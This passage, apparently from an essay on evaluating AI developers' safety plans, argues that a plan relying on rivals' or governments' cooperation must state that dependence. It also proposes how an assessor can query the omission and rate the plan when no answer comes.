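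I think both arguments succeed. The objection shows that nobody should accept a plan's overall claim while the plan omits a dependence that is essential to that claim. The defence shows that the lack of an agreement is no reason to drop the plan's safeguards, and that an assessor should judge those safeguards separately. It doesn't justify omitting the dependence, because a developer can state that it needs its rivals' cooperation even if it can't secure it.

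An assessor who finds an unstated dependence should ask the developer about it in writing and set a deadline for the reply. If the developer doesn't answer, the assessor should rate the plan as if the competitors or governments it depends on will not act. This is harsh on a developer with good private reasons to expect cooperation, but that developer can improve its rating by disclosing those reasons.
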